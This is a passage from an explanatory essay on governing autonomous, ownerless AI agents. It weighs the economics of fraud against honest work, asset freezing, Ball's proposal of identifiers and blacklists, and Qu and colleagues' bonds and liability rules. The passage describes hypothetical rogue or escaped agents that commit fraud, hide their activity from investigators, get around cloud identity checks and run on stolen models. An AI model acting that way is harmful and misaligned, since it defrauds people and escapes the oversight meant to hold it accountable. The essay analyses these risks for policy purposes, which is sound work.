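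Agents that commit crimes also attract more attention. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments and AI companies go after the most harmful agents first, and many of these fail to hide their activity. An agent that made a 100 percent markup from fraud could still grow if each copy lasted more than 20 days on average. If investigators found copies faster than that and took their money, fraud would be a worse way to grow than honest work at a 20 percent markup with an average life of three months.

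Taking the money may be the harder part. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself, as Qu and colleagues note. But companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, and an exchange or cloud provider can refuse coins it can trace to a theft. Stolen money is worth less to an agent if few sellers of computing will accept it.

Fraud by some agents would also hurt the honest ones. If the shop owner came to think an anonymous seller had a 10 percent chance of misusing her password, rather than 5 percent, the anonymity discount would rise from $5 to $10. The most she would pay the agent would fall from $8 to $3, less than its cost of $3.50. The agent would have to find another client or another kind of income.

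### Whether to let agents work lawfully

Ball concludes that governments shouldn't ban all self-sovereign agents, because a ban would deny lawful work to agents that might have been content with it, pushing them toward crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which in his view made the drug trade more harmful. He would instead give every agent a lasting identifier, tied to its human user if it has one. Agents without a human user could still trade, but any that turned to crime would be blacklisted and have their assets frozen.

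An identifier could also raise an agent's wages. If it cut the shop owner's discount for distrust from $5 to $1, she would pay up to $12 for the program instead of $8. Even after the official product became easier to use, she would pay up to $6 instead of $2, so the agent could make a sale it would otherwise have lost.

Opponents of admitting agents worry that the extra profit could pay for more copies and more computing. In Ånestrand's scenario, many countries make it a crime to pay or help rogue AIs, while a few welcome the extra workers. Governments also require cloud companies to check their customers' identities thoroughly. The companies object because rogue AIs are good customers, and many agents get around the checks.

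Ball's guess about subsistence wages somewhat weakens his case. If many identified agents compete for the same jobs, they will drive the price back to cost, and the threat of losing lawful work won't deter them much. At a 2 percent markup, an agent with $1,000 makes about $520 a year if it sets the profit aside. But a blacklist could also stop the agent from buying computing lawfully, a much heavier punishment. Ball thinks nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing anonymously, and his proposal probably depends more on that rule than on access to jobs.

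Ball also considers giving one identifier to all agents that run the same model, so that a crime by one could get all of them blacklisted. He hopes this would encourage AI agents that help build later models to align them well. It could also weaken an individual agent's reason to behave. If one offence were enough to blacklist them all, and 1,000 agents each had a 0.1 percent chance of committing one in a year, there would be a 63 percent chance that all of them lost their work, even if most of them were honest. Ball accepts that the threshold would have to be much higher than one offence.

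If an agent has no owner, it is also unclear who would pay for the damage it causes. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over the July attack, as Pearson and a co-author point out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026), but if an agent has no operator, there is nobody else to sue. In the summer of 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and run corporations and take responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), by asking what anyone could do to an agent with no money to lose and no body to imprison. A few US states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood.

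Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal status under which an agent could be sued or fined and would have to carry insurance or post a bond, money it would forfeit if it did harm. A bond would give the agent something to lose, but an agent that started with $1,000 and made a 2 percent markup would take 490 days to earn a $1,000 bond, and few serious harms cost so little. Someone else would usually have to put up the money and would then have a reason to watch the agent. Qu and colleagues worry that people might use an agent's legal status to avoid liability, so they would hold partly responsible anyone who enables the agent or profits from it.

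They also mention economic frictions for fully automated sellers. A fee equal to 2 percent of operating cost would barely affect a seller with a 100 percent markup, but it would eliminate a 2 percent markup. Thin margins would therefore make a small fee effective against agents that earn their money through honest work. The fee would not affect agents that earn it through fraud, and it would also hurt lawful companies that sell AI labor at thin margins.

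An agent running on a stolen model would probably not register, because registering could lead the model's developer to it. Ball's offer would appeal mainly to agents that people had deliberately released using open-weight models. It might still help against escaped agents, because clients and cloud companies would have more reason to suspect any agent without an identifier. A fraudulent agent could try to borrow or steal an identifier.
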